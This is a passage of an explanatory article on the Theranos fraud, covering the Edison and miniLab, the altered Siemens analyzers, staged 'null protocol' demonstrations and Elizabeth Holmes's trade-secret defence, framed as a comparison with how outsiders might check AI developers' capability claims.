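# Theranos: how trade secrecy hid a failing technology, and whether an AI developer could do the same

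## What was Theranos, and what did it say its machine could do?

Theranos was a private company in Palo Alto, California, that sold blood tests to the public from 2013 to 2016. Its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, said it had built a small machine that could run a full range of laboratory tests on a few drops of blood from a pricked finger. The company used that claim to raise more than $700 million. But its machine ran only about 12 tests, and the company ran the rest on other manufacturers' equipment. In 2022, separate juries convicted Holmes and her deputy, Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, of fraud.

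Much of the detailed record comes from a civil complaint that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US regulator of investment markets, filed against Holmes and the company in March 2018 (SEC 2018). Its claims are allegations, and both defendants settled without admitting or denying them, according to the SEC's *Theranos, CEO Holmes, and Former President Balwani Charged With Massive Fraud* (2018). But the criminal trials covered most of the same events, and the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, later upheld the convictions. Its opinion, *United States of America v. Elizabeth A. Holmes* (2025), is the more reliable source where it overlaps with the complaint.

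### The company's course, 2003 to 2018

Holmes founded Theranos in 2003, after dropping out of Stanford in her second year. For about a decade she ran it with little publicity, in what she called "stealth mode". Engineers worked on a small analyzer, the Theranos Sample Processing Unit (TSPU), and the company helped drug manufacturers with clinical trials. The SEC dated this work to the company's first five years. The Ninth Circuit dated the drug-company partnerships to 2008 and 2009 and said they soured quickly.

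By 2009 Theranos had almost run out of money. Holmes turned to Balwani, who was then her boyfriend (SEC 2018, complaint against Balwani). He guaranteed a line of credit and joined as president and chief operating officer. Until he left in 2016, he and Holmes were the company's only senior managing executives. She handled devices, the board and strategic partners, while he ran software, staff and daily operations, so very few people could compare what the laboratory was doing with what the company was telling outsiders.

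Early in 2010 the two of them decided to sell tests to the public through stores. The pharmacy chain Walgreens signed a contract that July, and the grocery chain Safeway did so in September (the SEC calls them "Pharmacy A" and "Grocery A" instead of naming them). They planned to put a new device, later called the miniLab, in the stores so that people could have their blood tested while they shopped. In presentations to Walgreens, Theranos promised that testing on its own analyzer could start by the last quarter of 2010.

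It did not start then. The miniLab was unfinished, and in 2011 Walgreens executives raised concerns that the device might need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and that every store might need certification as a laboratory. In 2012 the companies rewrote the contract in two phases. In the first, Theranos would carry samples from the stores to its central laboratories and test them on miniLabs there. In the second, the miniLabs would move into the stores once regulators had approved them.

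This contractual change mattered later because it meant Walgreens staff would not be able to see whether the machine worked. The original plan would have put the machine in the shop, but under the new one the shop sent samples away and got results back.

The first testing centre opened in September 2013 in a Walgreens in Palo Alto, and others followed in and around Phoenix, Arizona. The miniLab was still not ready, and Theranos never used it on a patient's sample. Instead, the laboratory used the older and much more limited TSPU, usually called the Edison, along with machines bought from other companies.

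Theranos was also close to running out of cash again. The SEC put the company's reserves in late 2013 at about $30 million, enough for a few months. In November, according to evidence that the Ninth Circuit cited, Balwani told Holmes that $15 million remained, while the company was spending up to $2 million a week. The public launch gave them something to show investors, and two rounds of share sales between late 2013 and 2015 brought in the $700 million.

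Fortune (2014) reported that by December 2014 investors valued Theranos at $9 billion and Holmes owned more than half of it. Its peak valuation is usually given as $9 billion, although Axios' *Elizabeth Holmes sentenced to 11 years in prison for Theranos fraud* (2022) gives nearly $11 billion. The SEC put the company's 2014 revenue at little more than $100,000.

Press reports and a federal inspection in late 2015 exposed problems at Theranos, and the company closed its clinical laboratories in 2016. It survived for two more years, toward the end with the help of a loan from Fortress. In a September 2018 letter to stockholders, Theranos (2018) said its bankers had approached more than 80 possible buyers. Of these, 17 had signed confidentiality agreements to look more closely, but none had made a deal. Fortress would take the intellectual property, unsecured creditors would get about $5 million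 of the at least $60 million they were owed, and shareholders would get nothing. Meyer (2018) reported in *‘We Are Now Out of Time.’ Theranos Is Finally Going to Dissolve* that formal dissolution was to begin the following week.

### The claim

According to the SEC, investors understood that someone would prick the patient's finger, collect a few drops of blood and put them onto a special cartridge. The cartridge would go into Theranos's own analyzer, and Theranos would send the results to the patient or doctor. Investors also understood that the whole process ran on one machine, which could work outside an ordinary laboratory and was faster, cheaper and more accurate than existing laboratories.

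The turnaround time Theranos promised varied with the audience. In 2010 Holmes and Balwani told Walgreens executives that results would take less than an hour. By the 2013 launch, the company was promising them in "a matter of hours". In November 2013 Theranos and Walgreens announced that tests would cost at most half of what Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, paid for the same test.

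Claims about the number of tests varied even more, though all the figures here are far above 12. Walgreens heard in 2010 that the miniLab could do about 90 percent of what a large central laboratory could do. A *Wall Street Journal* article at the launch described devices that automated more than 1,000 tests, while *Wired* reported hundreds. In *This CEO is out for blood*, a *Fortune* cover story, Parloff (2014) put the current menu at more than 200 and rising, and wrote that Theranos bought no analyzers from other companies. He published a long correction in December 2015. One investor heard that the analyzer could handle over 1,000 of the codes that American doctors use to bill for procedures.

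Some of the wording was more careful. In their launch announcement of September 2013, Theranos and Walgreens offered tests on a few drops of blood, which they said was a thousandth of the usual amount. The next sentence said the sample could come from a finger or be "a micro-sample taken from traditional methods", which means a needle in the arm. Readers could have inferred from that phrase that the fingerprick did not cover every test, but probably few did.

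Most of the claim's value came from two features. The first was that a single proprietary machine ran all the tests. A company that tested fingerprick blood on other firms' analyzers might still have had a decent business, but any competitor could have bought the same equipment. The SEC alleged that investors saw the ability to run everything on Theranos's own analyzer as a key competitive advantage.

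Holmes and Balwani told investors that the machine could already run hundreds of tests. Holmes could truthfully have said that she was trying to build a machine that would one day do this, and people do invest in hopes of that kind. Jina Choi, who directed the SEC's San Francisco office, said in the SEC announcement that innovators "must tell investors the truth about what their technology can do today".

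### Blood, assays and analyzers

An ordinary blood test starts with a venous draw, in which a needle draws blood from a vein in the arm into one or more tubes. A fingerstick sample is a few drops of capillary blood from a pricked fingertip, which Theranos collected in its own tiny container, the nanotainer. The small sample is more pleasant for the patient but harder for the laboratory to work with, because there is less blood to share between tests and little left for repeating one that goes wrong. If the laboratory dilutes the sample to make it go further, any measurement error grows when staff scale the result back up. Squeezing a finger can also burst red blood cells, which release potassium into the sample and make the potassium reading too high.

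An assay is a chemical test for one substance, and an analyzer is the machine that carries it out. According to the Ninth Circuit, Theranos's scientists developed about 300 assays for small samples, but only twelve ever ran on the company's Edison analyzer.

Different types of assay need different equipment. An immunoassay uses antibodies, which are proteins that bind to a particular target, and measures a signal such as light to determine how much of the target they have bound. Tests for HIV and the pregnancy hormone hCG are usually immunoassays. General chemistry assays make routine measurements of substances such as calcium, sodium and potassium, using reagents that change colour or electrodes that respond to a salt. Counting blood cells requires yet another kind of equipment. A conventional laboratory therefore owns several kinds of large machine, each able to process many patients' samples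 quickly.

The Edison could run only immunoassays, one sample at a time. The miniLab was supposed to combine these with the other methods in one box. Offering "a full range of tests" therefore depended on engineering as well as chemistry, because several instruments had to fit inside a device the size of a desktop computer and still produce reliable results from a few drops of blood. At launch, Theranos had not finished combining the methods or completed the verification that any miniLab test needed before the laboratory could use it for patients.

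### Who checks a laboratory

Patients cannot tell a right potassium result from a wrong one, so laboratories depend on routine checks. In quality control, staff test a material whose correct value they already know and see whether the machine's result matches. According to a summary in the Elizabeth Holmes Case Archive's *Erika Cheung Testimony & Transcripts*, Cheung, who worked in the Theranos laboratory from October 2013 until about April 2014, agreed at Holmes's trial that unresolved quality-control failures stopped patient results from going out. In proficiency testing, an external body sends samples whose values the laboratory does not know, then grades the laboratory's results. This is a modest form of independent validation, meaning a test of a claim by people whom the claimant does not control, on samples the claimant did not choose.

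Two federal agencies oversee these routines, and they check different things. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) certifies and inspects clinical laboratories under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA). Its inspectors check how a laboratory operates, including its staff, procedures, records and quality control. When Theranos launched, The Dark Report (2013), a trade publication for laboratories, reported that the tests would go through Theranos's CLIA-certified laboratory. The certification was real, but it did not mean that the government had examined the new analyzer and found that it did what Holmes described.

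The FDA is responsible for examining the device. A manufacturer that wants to sell a diagnostic device generally has to obtain either clearance, by giving the FDA evidence that the device is as safe and effective as one already on the market, or approval, which is more demanding. The FDA had historically chosen not to require clearance for laboratory-developed tests, which a laboratory designs and uses only in-house. This practice suited hospital laboratories that adapted methods for their own patients. Holmes argued that it also covered Theranos, because she was not selling the machine. FDA officials told her in late 2013 and during 2014 that they disagreed. Meanwhile, she told investors that Theranos was seeking approval voluntarily.

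CMS inspected laboratories, and the FDA reviewed devices that companies sold. A new machine that never left its maker's laboratory could therefore process patients' blood for some time before any outsider checked the machine itself.

### Secrecy, and why the case bears on AI developers

Protecting trade secrets gave Theranos a respectable reason to keep people away from its device. A trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. With a patent, by contrast, the inventor publishes the method in exchange for a temporary monopoly. A company can rely on a trade secret without registering it or having an official examine it. The owner restricts access and asks visitors, partners and staff to sign confidentiality agreements. Companies with excellent products routinely do this, so an outsider can infer very little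 about a machine from the fact that it is kept secret.

Trade secrecy was one of four ways Theranos hid the gap between what it said its machine could do and what the machine could actually do. The company also used other companies' analyzers in place of its own, including during demonstrations for visitors. It recruited famous board members, whose reputations reassured people who could not judge the technology. Finally, it limited who could test the device and on what terms.

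The comparison between Theranos and AI developers rests on how little outsiders can check. Anyone with an account can try an AI system once its developer has released it, and mistaken claims about released systems tend to be discovered. But some of developers' most important claims are about internal research capability, meaning what their systems can do in the developer's own research, including systems that nobody outside has used. An outsider is about as poorly placed to check these claims as a Walgreens executive was to check the miniLab in 2013. The claims matter to investors, who want to know how fast a company is moving, and to governments, which want to know how much time they have.

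None of this is evidence that any AI developer is behaving as Theranos did. The incentives also differ, because Holmes only had reason to make her machine look better than it was, whereas an AI developer may sometimes prefer to look less capable, for instance if a frightening result would bring regulation or delay a release. So each of the four methods needs to be tested both as a way to exaggerate capability and as a way to hide it. That requires knowing exactly how each method worked at Theranos, starting with the machines.

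## Which machines ran the tests, and how was this hidden?

The Edison was a box about the size of a desktop computer, with a screen and a small door on the front. An operator put blood into a plastic cartridge that already held the chemicals for a test and slid the cartridge through the door. Inside, a robot moved the liquids much as a technician would with a pipette, and a detector measured the light that the reaction gave off. Holmes described the device this way under oath in July 2017, in testimony recorded in the SEC's *In the Matter of Theranos, Inc* (2017), though she answered many other questions by saying that she did not know or could not remember.

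The Edison could run only immunoassays because it had a single detector and no equipment for general chemistry or cell counts. Holmes said each sample took between 18 minutes and an hour, depending on the test, and the next one had to wait. That might have been acceptable for a machine testing one patient at a time in a shop.

The number of immunoassays the Edison could run depends on what "validated" means. Holmes told the SEC that about 90 of Theranos's small-sample assays had been developed and validated on the Edison, meaning that its scientists had tested them against what they took to be the FDA's guidance on developing assays. The clinical laboratory validated tests separately, and its director had to approve each one before staff could use it on patients. Holmes recalled about 15 tests completing that process. Theranos's written answers in a lawsuit listed 12, and she said she had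 no reason to doubt them. She also said she had not known in any substantive way how the two kinds of validation differed.

Somebody at Theranos could have believed in good faith that the Edison "ran" 90 tests, even though patients could get only 12 on it. But 90 is far fewer than the hundreds Holmes advertised, and the number in use was sometimes lower than 12. In January 2014, four months after the launch, Holmes wrote to the FDA that the laboratory was running only four assays on the device for patients: vitamin D, two thyroid tests, and PSA, a protein that doctors measure when they suspect prostate cancer. She later guessed that this was because few patients had ordered fingerstick tests by then.

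### Why the miniLab was not ready

The miniLab was meant to overcome the Edison's limits by adding detectors. Holmes said the aim was to "take the lab and put it in a box". Engineers wanted it to measure fluorescence, to help detect the genetic material of viruses and bacteria, and light absorption, which many chemistry tests rely on. They also wanted a microscope for looking at cells.

In June 2013, three months before the launch, an employee told Balwani that staff planned to run nothing on the miniLab at an upcoming meeting, because the general chemistry and ELISA assays were "not performing adequately for a demo at the moment". An ELISA is a common type of immunoassay, so the miniLab was having trouble even with the method that the Edison already used. Balwani forwarded the exchange to Holmes, who told the SEC that she did not remember it. She had expected problems, as with any new technology,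 but said she never knew of any "showstoppers".

Holmes gave a related defence in her criminal appeal, saying that a company scientist, Ian Gibbons, had told her in 2010 that the device could run any test. Prosecutors answered in the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Brief for the United States as Appellee* (2023) that Gibbons's presentations from the time described what the machine "will be capable" of. They also pointed to one of Holmes's own witnesses, who agreed at trial that even in 2016 it would have been inaccurate to claim that a Theranos device could currently run about 200 assays. The prosecutors were arguing a case, but the future tense in Gibbons's presentations is hard to dismiss. A founder could easily turn "will" into "can" over several years of pitching, and Holmes was still saying "can" at launch, when the machine was not working.

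### Altering other companies' machines

Theranos had fallen back on the Edison, which could run little besides immunoassays, while Walgreens expected a broad menu of fingerstick tests. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2018), Holmes and Balwani asked Theranos's engineers in July 2013 to modify commercial analyzers to accept fingerstick samples. The scientists had about two months to move as many tests as possible onto the modified analyzers.

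The most important of these machines was the Siemens ADVIA 1800, a chemistry analyzer that Holmes estimated at five or six feet across. It normally worked with blood from a vein. Engineers overrode its software so that it followed Theranos's own procedure for small volumes, and they replaced its sample cups. The machine cannot use all the liquid in an ordinary cup, so the laboratory has to put in much more blood than the test consumes. Theranos moulded cups of a different shape that left less blood unused.

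Theranos also adapted three machines for the complete blood count, a common panel that counts and describes the different blood cells. Two were flow cytometers, which identify cells by the light they give off, and the third was a blood-cell analyzer from Drew Scientific. Theranos contributed chemistry for these tests as well, including antibodies that attached to particular cells and made them light up.

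Altering the machines took real engineering, and Theranos applied for patents on some of it. But the altered machines ran under conditions their manufacturers had not designed them for, so Theranos itself had to show that the results were still accurate. The Ninth Circuit's *Order and Amended Opinion* (2025) notes that federal inspectors later found quality-control failures on the altered analyzers as well as on the Edison.

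### What dilution does to a result

A better sample cup wastes less blood but doesn't increase the amount collected. If a laboratory dilutes a small sample to make it go further, the loss of accuracy depends on how much it dilutes the sample and how the machine's error varies.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the true value of some substance in a patient's blood is 4.0 units, and the analyzer's reading can be off by up to 0.05 units however much of the substance is in the sample. With an undiluted sample, the analyzer reads between 3.95 and 4.05, so the error is at most 0.05 divided by 4.0, or 1.25%.

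If staff dilute the sample fivefold, the mixture contains 0.8 units, but the machine can still be off by 0.05, so it reads between 0.75 and 0.85. Staff then multiply by five to undo the dilution and get a result between 3.75 and 4.25. The error has grown to up to 0.25 units, or 6.25% of the true value. In general, if the machine's fixed error is *s*, the true value is *x* and the dilution factor is *D*, the relative error is *D* × *s* / *x*.

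Averaging repeated measurements divides the random error only by the square root of their number, so bringing 6.25% back down to 1.25% would take 25 measurements. Each uses a fifth as much blood as an undiluted measurement, so together they would need five times as much blood as a single undiluted measurement, which would be just as precise.

Diluting the sample can also introduce errors. If a technician or a robot adds 2% too little blood, the final result comes out 2% too low, however good the analyzer is. Dilution may also push the concentration of the substance being tested below the lowest level that the manufacturer designed the machine to measure.

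Laboratories routinely dilute samples that are too concentrated for a machine to read, and this reduces accuracy only slightly when the machine's error shrinks along with the signal. Dilution becomes a problem when a laboratory dilutes a normal sample because it has too little blood, and the concentration drops to a level where fixed noise matters.

### The count

By the SEC's count, Theranos offered patients more than 200 kinds of test. The SEC divided them as follows.

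| Where the test ran | Kinds of test | Usual sample |
|---|---|---|
| Edison | 12 at its height | Fingerstick |
| Modified analyzers | About 50 to 60 | Fingerstick |
| Standard commercial machines, or outside laboratories | More than 100 | Blood from a vein |

So the company's own device ran less than 6% of the tests on the menu at best. This is consistent with Theranos's answers in the lawsuit, which listed about 49 tests on the modified ADVIA and the blood count on the other altered machines.

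The table counts kinds of test rather than patients' results, and a few popular tests can make up a large share of a laboratory's work. But most of the results also seem to have come from commercial machines. Erika Cheung, who tested patient samples on the Edison, said at Holmes's trial that the laboratory did the vast majority of its patient testing on unmodified commercial machines. Holmes told the SEC that the company's Arizona laboratory had only commercially available equipment, and most of the Walgreens testing centres were in Arizona. Theranos had stopped using the Edison by July 2015.

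### What employees said about the Edison

Employees testified at both criminal trials that the Edison, which ran only 12 of the tests, consistently failed quality control and could not produce accurate results. According to the Ninth Circuit, they said so at the time to Holmes and Balwani, who dismissed the concerns or blamed something other than the machine. Holmes and Balwani also kept pushing laboratory staff to put more tests on it.

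Scientists at Theranos warned of problems before the launch. Surekha Gangakhedkar, a longtime scientist there, described persistent problems with one version of the device after another. Holmes was pressing the scientists to validate assays quickly, but the U.S. Attorney's Office said that by the launch date they had not validated any for patients on any version. Several scientists resigned because they expected the company to use unreliable devices on patients. Holmes responded that she had made a promise to Walgreens and did not have much choice but to go ahead.

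Cheung testified that quality control failed at alarming rates after the launch. Tyler Shultz, a colleague whose grandfather sat on the board, took similar concerns directly to Holmes. At trial, Holmes conceded that federal inspectors had later confirmed the quality-control problems that he and Cheung raised in early 2014.

Adam Rosendorff, the laboratory director from April 2013 until November 2014, was formally responsible for the results. He too raised concerns with Holmes and Balwani, and came to believe that the company cared "more about PR and fundraising than about patient care". He resigned because he felt pressured to vouch for results he did not trust. Theranos replaced him with Sunil Dhawan, Balwani's dermatologist, who visited the laboratory twice and worked about ten hours for the company that year.

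The problems seem to have gone beyond the normal friction of a new laboratory. Quality-control failures happen everywhere, and a defence lawyer could fairly say that unhappy former employees remember the worst days, but several people with different jobs described the same machine in the same way, some of them over a year apart. Documents from the time also show staff recommending a switch to "traditional methods", and Holmes and Balwani texted each other that the laboratory was a "disaster zone".

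Kingshuk Das, who became laboratory director in December 2015, reviewed the Edison's record and told Holmes that it had been reporting prostate-related results for women at levels that should appear only in men. Prosecutors called the explanations she gave him implausible. Theranos later voided the Edison's patient results.

### How the demonstrations worked

Holmes and Balwani demonstrated the machine to many investors who visited the laboratory. Some of these demonstrations were probably honest, since Holmes told the SEC that she had often put blood into a device and produced a result in front of visitors, and the Edison could do this for a few tests. Others followed a different procedure.

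On 13 August 2013 an employee emailed Holmes a list of devices for a meeting the next day: an Edison, a compact version of the miniLab called the 4S, and two ordinary miniLabs. He had set the first three to run a "null protocol", which made a device appear to run without testing anything. The second miniLab could not run even the null protocol, because its old pipette nozzles failed as soon as the program started. He suggested keeping it in the room "for show". He also asked whether Holmes would like an older Edison that could run demonstration software, and she replied that she would.

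The null protocol was easy to use because the cartridge determined which program the Edison ran. Each cartridge carried a bar code, and according to Holmes the device sent the code to a server, which selected the program. The program could run a real test on the blood, or it could move the robot without doing any chemistry. A visitor would see a working screen and perhaps hear the machine moving, but could not tell which program it was running.

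Holmes told the SEC that she did not recognise the term "null protocol" and guessed that it referred to a routine check. She agreed that Theranos used what she called a "dummy protocol" in demonstrations, to let people see the interface or watch the inside of the instrument move. Such a demonstration is acceptable if visitors know what they are watching, but it is deceptive if somebody has just taken their blood and they think the machine is testing it.

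In demonstrations, a phlebotomist pricked the visitor's finger and collected a few drops of blood in a nanotainer. Staff sometimes put the sample into the device on display and sometimes took it away for processing. The Ninth Circuit wrote that Theranos led its guests to believe that the Edison or miniLab in front of them was analysing their blood, when it was running the null protocol instead and some of their samples were going to other companies' machines.

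The commercial analyzers were out of visitors' sight. Holmes said they were too large to move and stayed in the clinical laboratory. Members of the product team ran the demonstration samples there, outside the process used for patients' samples, and reported the results later. When asked whether she had ever told visitors that commercial machines would test their blood, Holmes answered, "Not in the context of a demonstration, no."

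Moving the sample to a machine that worked made the demonstration more convincing than the null protocol alone could have, because the visitor received real results. Wrong results would eventually have raised suspicion. The visitor could not tell from the number which machine had produced it. A sceptical visitor who compared it with a result from another laboratory might well have found that the two agreed, and concluded that the Edison was accurate.

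The SEC alleged that in July and August 2013, just before the launch, Holmes had staff put Edisons and miniLabs in the room where Walgreens executives gave blood, and that Theranos then ran some of their tests on modified analyzers. She also had staff place many miniLabs in a room inside the clinical laboratory, and took a group of executives on a tour of it. The executives believed the rows of machines were testing patients, but Theranos could use the miniLabs only for research.

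In her testimony the previous year, Holmes had said she did not recall asking staff to bring in rows of devices for a demonstration. She remembered Theranos devices on racks in the research laboratory, where staff were checking, for example, whether they overheated. The SEC's more specific account remained an allegation because the civil case settled. Testimony at the criminal trial supports the account of the Walgreens demonstrations. Witnesses said Holmes led the executives to believe that a Theranos device on display was testing their blood.

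### Removing tests from the order

Some investors wanted to try the service as ordinary customers, by taking a doctor's order to a Walgreens store. This was risky for Theranos because it did not control which tests the doctor ordered. If the order included a test that Theranos could not run from a fingerprick, the investor would need to have blood drawn from the arm. The SEC alleged that Holmes told employees to remove such tests from investors' orders.

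An October 2014 email shows how staff planned for visitors from a firm that was advising Theranos on finding investors and later considered investing itself. The employee who wrote the plan said he was working from two assumptions that came from Holmes: staff must not draw blood from a vein, and they could not tell the visitors that their test order called for it.

Under his plan, staff would remove from the order any test that was not yet available by fingerstick. If every test was available but together they needed too much blood, staff would remove tests until a fingerstick would provide enough blood for the rest. One weakness he listed was that a visitor who paid in the store would get a receipt showing only the remaining tests, and might ask about the others. He proposed that an employee come out, welcome the visitor into the draw room and "distract them from looking at the receipt".

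Holmes told the SEC that she did not remember the email or giving those instructions. As she understood it, the visitors had asked to experience a fingerprick, and Theranos normally asked customers whether they were willing to drop a test. She believed that staff had done so on this visit, although she had not seen any document that showed it. If that was the practice, it's odd that the employee thought he was not allowed to tell the visitors why tests were missing, and that anyone planned to distract them from a receipt when they had already agreed to what was on it.

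The null protocol's fake runs misled visitors about one machine, whereas secretly removing a few tests from a visitor's order led that visitor to think a fingerprick was enough for any test a doctor might request. Investors were putting money into this broader claim.

### Did the volume of samples force the change?

Holmes's main explanation for using other companies' machines was that there were too many samples. She had designed the Edison to sit in a shop and test one customer at a time. She told the SEC that once Walgreens and Theranos decided to send blood to a central laboratory, 1,000 or even 10,000 samples might arrive together, and only large commercial analyzers could process them fast enough. She repeated this at her trial in November 2021. Fierce Biotech reported that she blamed Walgreens for changing its mind about testing in the stores. A former Walgreens employee disputed that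 account and said the chain's lawyers had warned against putting the devices in stores without regulatory oversight.

Her argument has some merit. At half an hour per sample, an Edison running day and night could process 48 samples a day, so a laboratory receiving 1,000 a day would need at least 21 Edisons, and more if patients needed several tests each. Buying a large analyzer is a sensible way to avoid that. If Theranos had owned a small machine that could run every test, but slowly, the volume of samples would have been a good reason to use a faster one.

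But Theranos did not own such a machine. The Edison could not measure sodium, run other general chemistry tests or count blood cells, so more time or more devices would not have helped. The miniLab was supposed to do those things, but Theranos had not finished it.

The timing doesn't fit very well either. Walgreens and Theranos agreed in 2012 to use central laboratories, and Holmes said she knew before 2013 that samples would arrive there in bulk. Yet according to the SEC, the instruction to alter the commercial analyzers came in July 2013, when it was becoming clear that the miniLab would miss the launch. The revised contract had also called for testing on miniLabs in the central laboratories, so the move to a central laboratory alone gave Walgreens no reason to expect different machines. And by Holmes's own account, few patients had come in for fingerstick tests by January 2014. She could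 fairly reply that a laboratory has to prepare for the demand it expects, but heavy demand cannot have been the reason only four assays were running on the Edison that month.

The larger problem is that sample volume would explain why Theranos changed machines, but not what it told people about them. Holmes said she thought she had told Walgreens that the nanotainers would go to equipment able to handle many samples at once. But Walgreens executives believed that a Theranos machine would run the vast majority of tests. At the end of 2013 Walgreens agreed to pay part of a $100 million "innovation fee" early, and the SEC alleged that it would not have done so if it had known about the commercial analyzers. When Safeway's general counsel asked about a rumour that Theranos's devices were in trouble, Holmes and Balwani told him there was no technological problem and that the device could run 90%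 of the tests doctors typically requested.

Investors heard similar things. PFM, a fund that invested in Theranos in 2014 and later sued it, sent the company two pages of questions in January 2014 to make sure it understood the technology. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Theranos answered that there were no limitations. Holmes told the fund that Theranos made its own analyzers and that the miniLab was being used to test patients. Another investor heard that Theranos manufactured all of its analyzers at its plant in Newark, California. Some investors also received a presentation that showed the Edison and miniLab under the heading "Theranos Systems" but didn't show a Siemens machine.

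Holmes also told the SEC that Theranos had been open about drawing blood from veins, and that people inside the company treated vein draws as more or less synonymous with commercial machines. By this reasoning, an investor who had a vein draw at Walgreens had in effect learned that Theranos used commercial machines. Theranos had promised Walgreens to keep vein draws below 10% of patients, but never got below 40%. But when PFM's managing partner had a vein draw and asked about it, Holmes and Balwani assured him that the test had still run on Theranos's device.

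Holmes testified that she kept quiet about the altered Siemens machines to protect a trade secret. Balwani seems to have understood how little people knew. In 2015, while a reporter was investigating the company, he texted Holmes that they should think about telling people that Theranos had a large conventional laboratory, which he said would "shock people."

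## How did trade secrecy keep partners, investors and staff from the truth?

Holmes explained the secrecy to the jury on 23 November 2021, her third day of testimony at her trial. She said Theranos had invented a way to run tiny samples on commercial analyzers such as the Siemens ADVIA, and its lawyers had advised her to protect the invention as a trade secret, so she did not tell investors or Walgreens about it. "If we disclosed that information, we would lose trade secret protection," she said, as quoted in Good Morning America's *Theranos founder Elizabeth Holmes owns key allegations during testimony in criminal trial*. She added that Siemens had more engineers and money and could easily have copied the work.

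Courthouse News reported that Holmes called the inventions "a big deal" and feared Theranos would go out of business if people learned of them. She also said she had asked the whole board about keeping them secret, and it had agreed that this was right. O'Brien's CNN article *What we've learned so far from Elizabeth Holmes' testimony* reported her saying that Theranos did tell the FDA and board members about the machines. But James Mattis, a retired general and former board member, had testified earlier in the trial that he did not recall the subject coming up.

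Holmes now conceded that Theranos had run patients' blood on other companies' machines and kept quiet about it, which was much of what prosecutors had spent weeks establishing. The jury still had to decide why the company had kept quiet, because wire fraud, the main charge, requires an intent to defraud. A founder who keeps quiet on her lawyers' advice, to protect an invention, may not have that intent. The Courthouse News reporter, writing before prosecutors had cross-examined Holmes, found her credible and thought her answers could persuade jurors who had not followed the story in the press.

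### What was sound in the defence

Theranos's changes to the software and sample cups of the ADVIA, a Siemens analyzer, may well have qualified as trade secrets. *The DTSA and the New Secrecy Ecology* (Lobel, 2017) quotes the definition in the 2016 federal statute, which covers all kinds of scientific, technical and engineering information, including prototypes, methods and processes. State law governed in 2013, and nearly all states had adopted a model statute with a somewhat narrower definition. The changes would probably fit either definition, even though Siemens built the machine.

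Theranos's patent applications on some of this work don't invalidate the defence. An American patent application normally stays confidential for its first 18 months, so a company can sensibly keep a method secret during that time.

Theranos's confidentiality agreements and closed laboratories were not suspicious in themselves. Before the trial, Holmes's lawyers argued that such measures were common and of a kind that California law requires from companies with trade secrets to protect. Judge Edward Davila recorded the argument in *Order Re: Motions in Limine* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2021), which decided what evidence the jury could hear. Menell (2017) likewise writes in *Tailoring a Public Policy Exception to Trade Secret Protection* that employers risk losing legal protection if they don't ask staff to sign confidentiality agreements.

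Theranos arguably had a good reason to hide even the fact that it used Siemens machines. If Siemens engineers had heard that somebody was running fingerprick samples on an ADVIA, they would have known it was possible and might have worked out how to do it.

### Where the defence breaks down

The argument applies only to the machines that Theranos altered. Theranos ran many more tests on standard commercial machines or sent them to outside laboratories, and using a Siemens analyzer as Siemens intended involved no invention. Siemens presumably also knew that it had sold analyzers to Theranos. A secret method of handling small samples could not explain why Balwani expected people to be shocked by news of Theranos's large conventional laboratory.

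The altered machines are a harder case, but Theranos could have told its partners about them safely, because a company does not lose a trade secret by sharing it with people who have promised to keep it confidential. IPWatchdog's *The Dark Side of Secrecy*, a 2019 commentary on an intellectual-property news site, reports that Theranos obtained confidentiality agreements from everyone who came into contact with the company. By Holmes's own account, the company had already told the FDA and the board about the alterations. She could have told Walgreens, under the same kind of promise, that Theranos ran some tests on commercial machines it had altered, without describing how.

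Holmes could reply that every extra listener makes a leak more likely, and that an investor in one diagnostics company may well hold shares in another. Those are good reasons to withhold the design of the cup, but not to keep Walgreens from knowing whose machines it was relying on.

Holmes's fear of Siemens also undercuts her defence. If Siemens could have matched the service by changing some software and some cups, Theranos lacked much of the competitive advantage that investors thought they were buying, at least for the tests on the altered machines. A greater risk of copying would have given her more reason for secrecy, but it would also have made the secret more important to someone deciding whether to buy shares.

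Theranos also gave outsiders false information. Parloff's cover story in *Fortune* incorrectly said that the company bought no analyzers from third parties. Prosecutors alleged that Holmes and Balwani made false statements to reporters and then sent the resulting articles to potential investors. Holmes also told the investment fund PFM directly that Theranos made its own analyzers.

A trade secret entitles its owner to refuse to explain how it does something, but not to make false statements about what it does. Holmes could have answered that Theranos did not discuss its equipment. Careful investors might have wondered why, and some might have walked away, but they would have known that Theranos was withholding something.

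Holmes said lawyers had advised her to keep an invention confidential. That is ordinary advice, and it does little to justify telling an investor that Theranos manufactured all of its analyzers.

### Silence and half-truths

Under American law, a person who stays silent on a subject usually commits no fraud unless she has a duty to speak, for instance because a statute requires disclosure or the other party is relying on her as a trustee. But courts can treat a half-truth, a statement that is accurate as far as it goes but misleads because of what it leaves out, as a misrepresentation. Anyone who chooses to speak about a subject has to say enough not to mislead.

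A man selling a used car may not be at fault if he never mentions the engine. But if he says he put in a new engine last year and leaves out that it has since failed, he has told a half-truth, even though every word is accurate.

Holmes may have done something similar with Walgreens. She recalled telling the chain that its samples would go to equipment able to handle many at once. If she did, the statement was accurate but left out who made the equipment. Walgreens executives were expecting miniLabs, so they would naturally have pictured a bank of Theranos machines.

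Prosecutors also planned to show that in August 2014 Holmes told employees how to answer customers who asked about carbon dioxide results that Theranos had withheld. The employees were to say that the test was temporarily unavailable for that sample and that the company was growing as fast as it could. Whether this was a half-truth or simply false depends on why Theranos had withheld the results, but it would probably have led customers to suspect a busy laboratory rather than an unreliable test.

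The indictment accused Holmes and Balwani of making false statements to investors and failing to disclose material facts. Trade secrecy could at most justify withholding facts, not making false statements.

Doctors needed to know which type of machine had run a test so that they could compare results. According to prosecutors, Theranos reported results for HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the past few months, without saying what type of analyzer had produced them. Different methods gave different numbers, so a doctor comparing two reports could conclude that a patient's condition had changed when only the method had. Prosecutors said this happened with a patient of a Dr. Phelan, and that Theranos employees discussed the case in emails. Holmes's lawyers objected that nothing tied her to the incident. Naming the type of analyzer on the report would have warned the doctor without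 revealing how Theranos had altered the machine.

Theranos also used trade secrecy to justify withholding test data. In May 2016 the Petrie-Flom Center (2016), a health-law centre at Harvard, noted that the company still had not released data it had promised the previous autumn and was now promising it for August. But accuracy data need not reveal a method. A table comparing Theranos's results with another laboratory's for the same blood would show how much they differed without helping Siemens copy the technology.

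### What the judge let the jury hear

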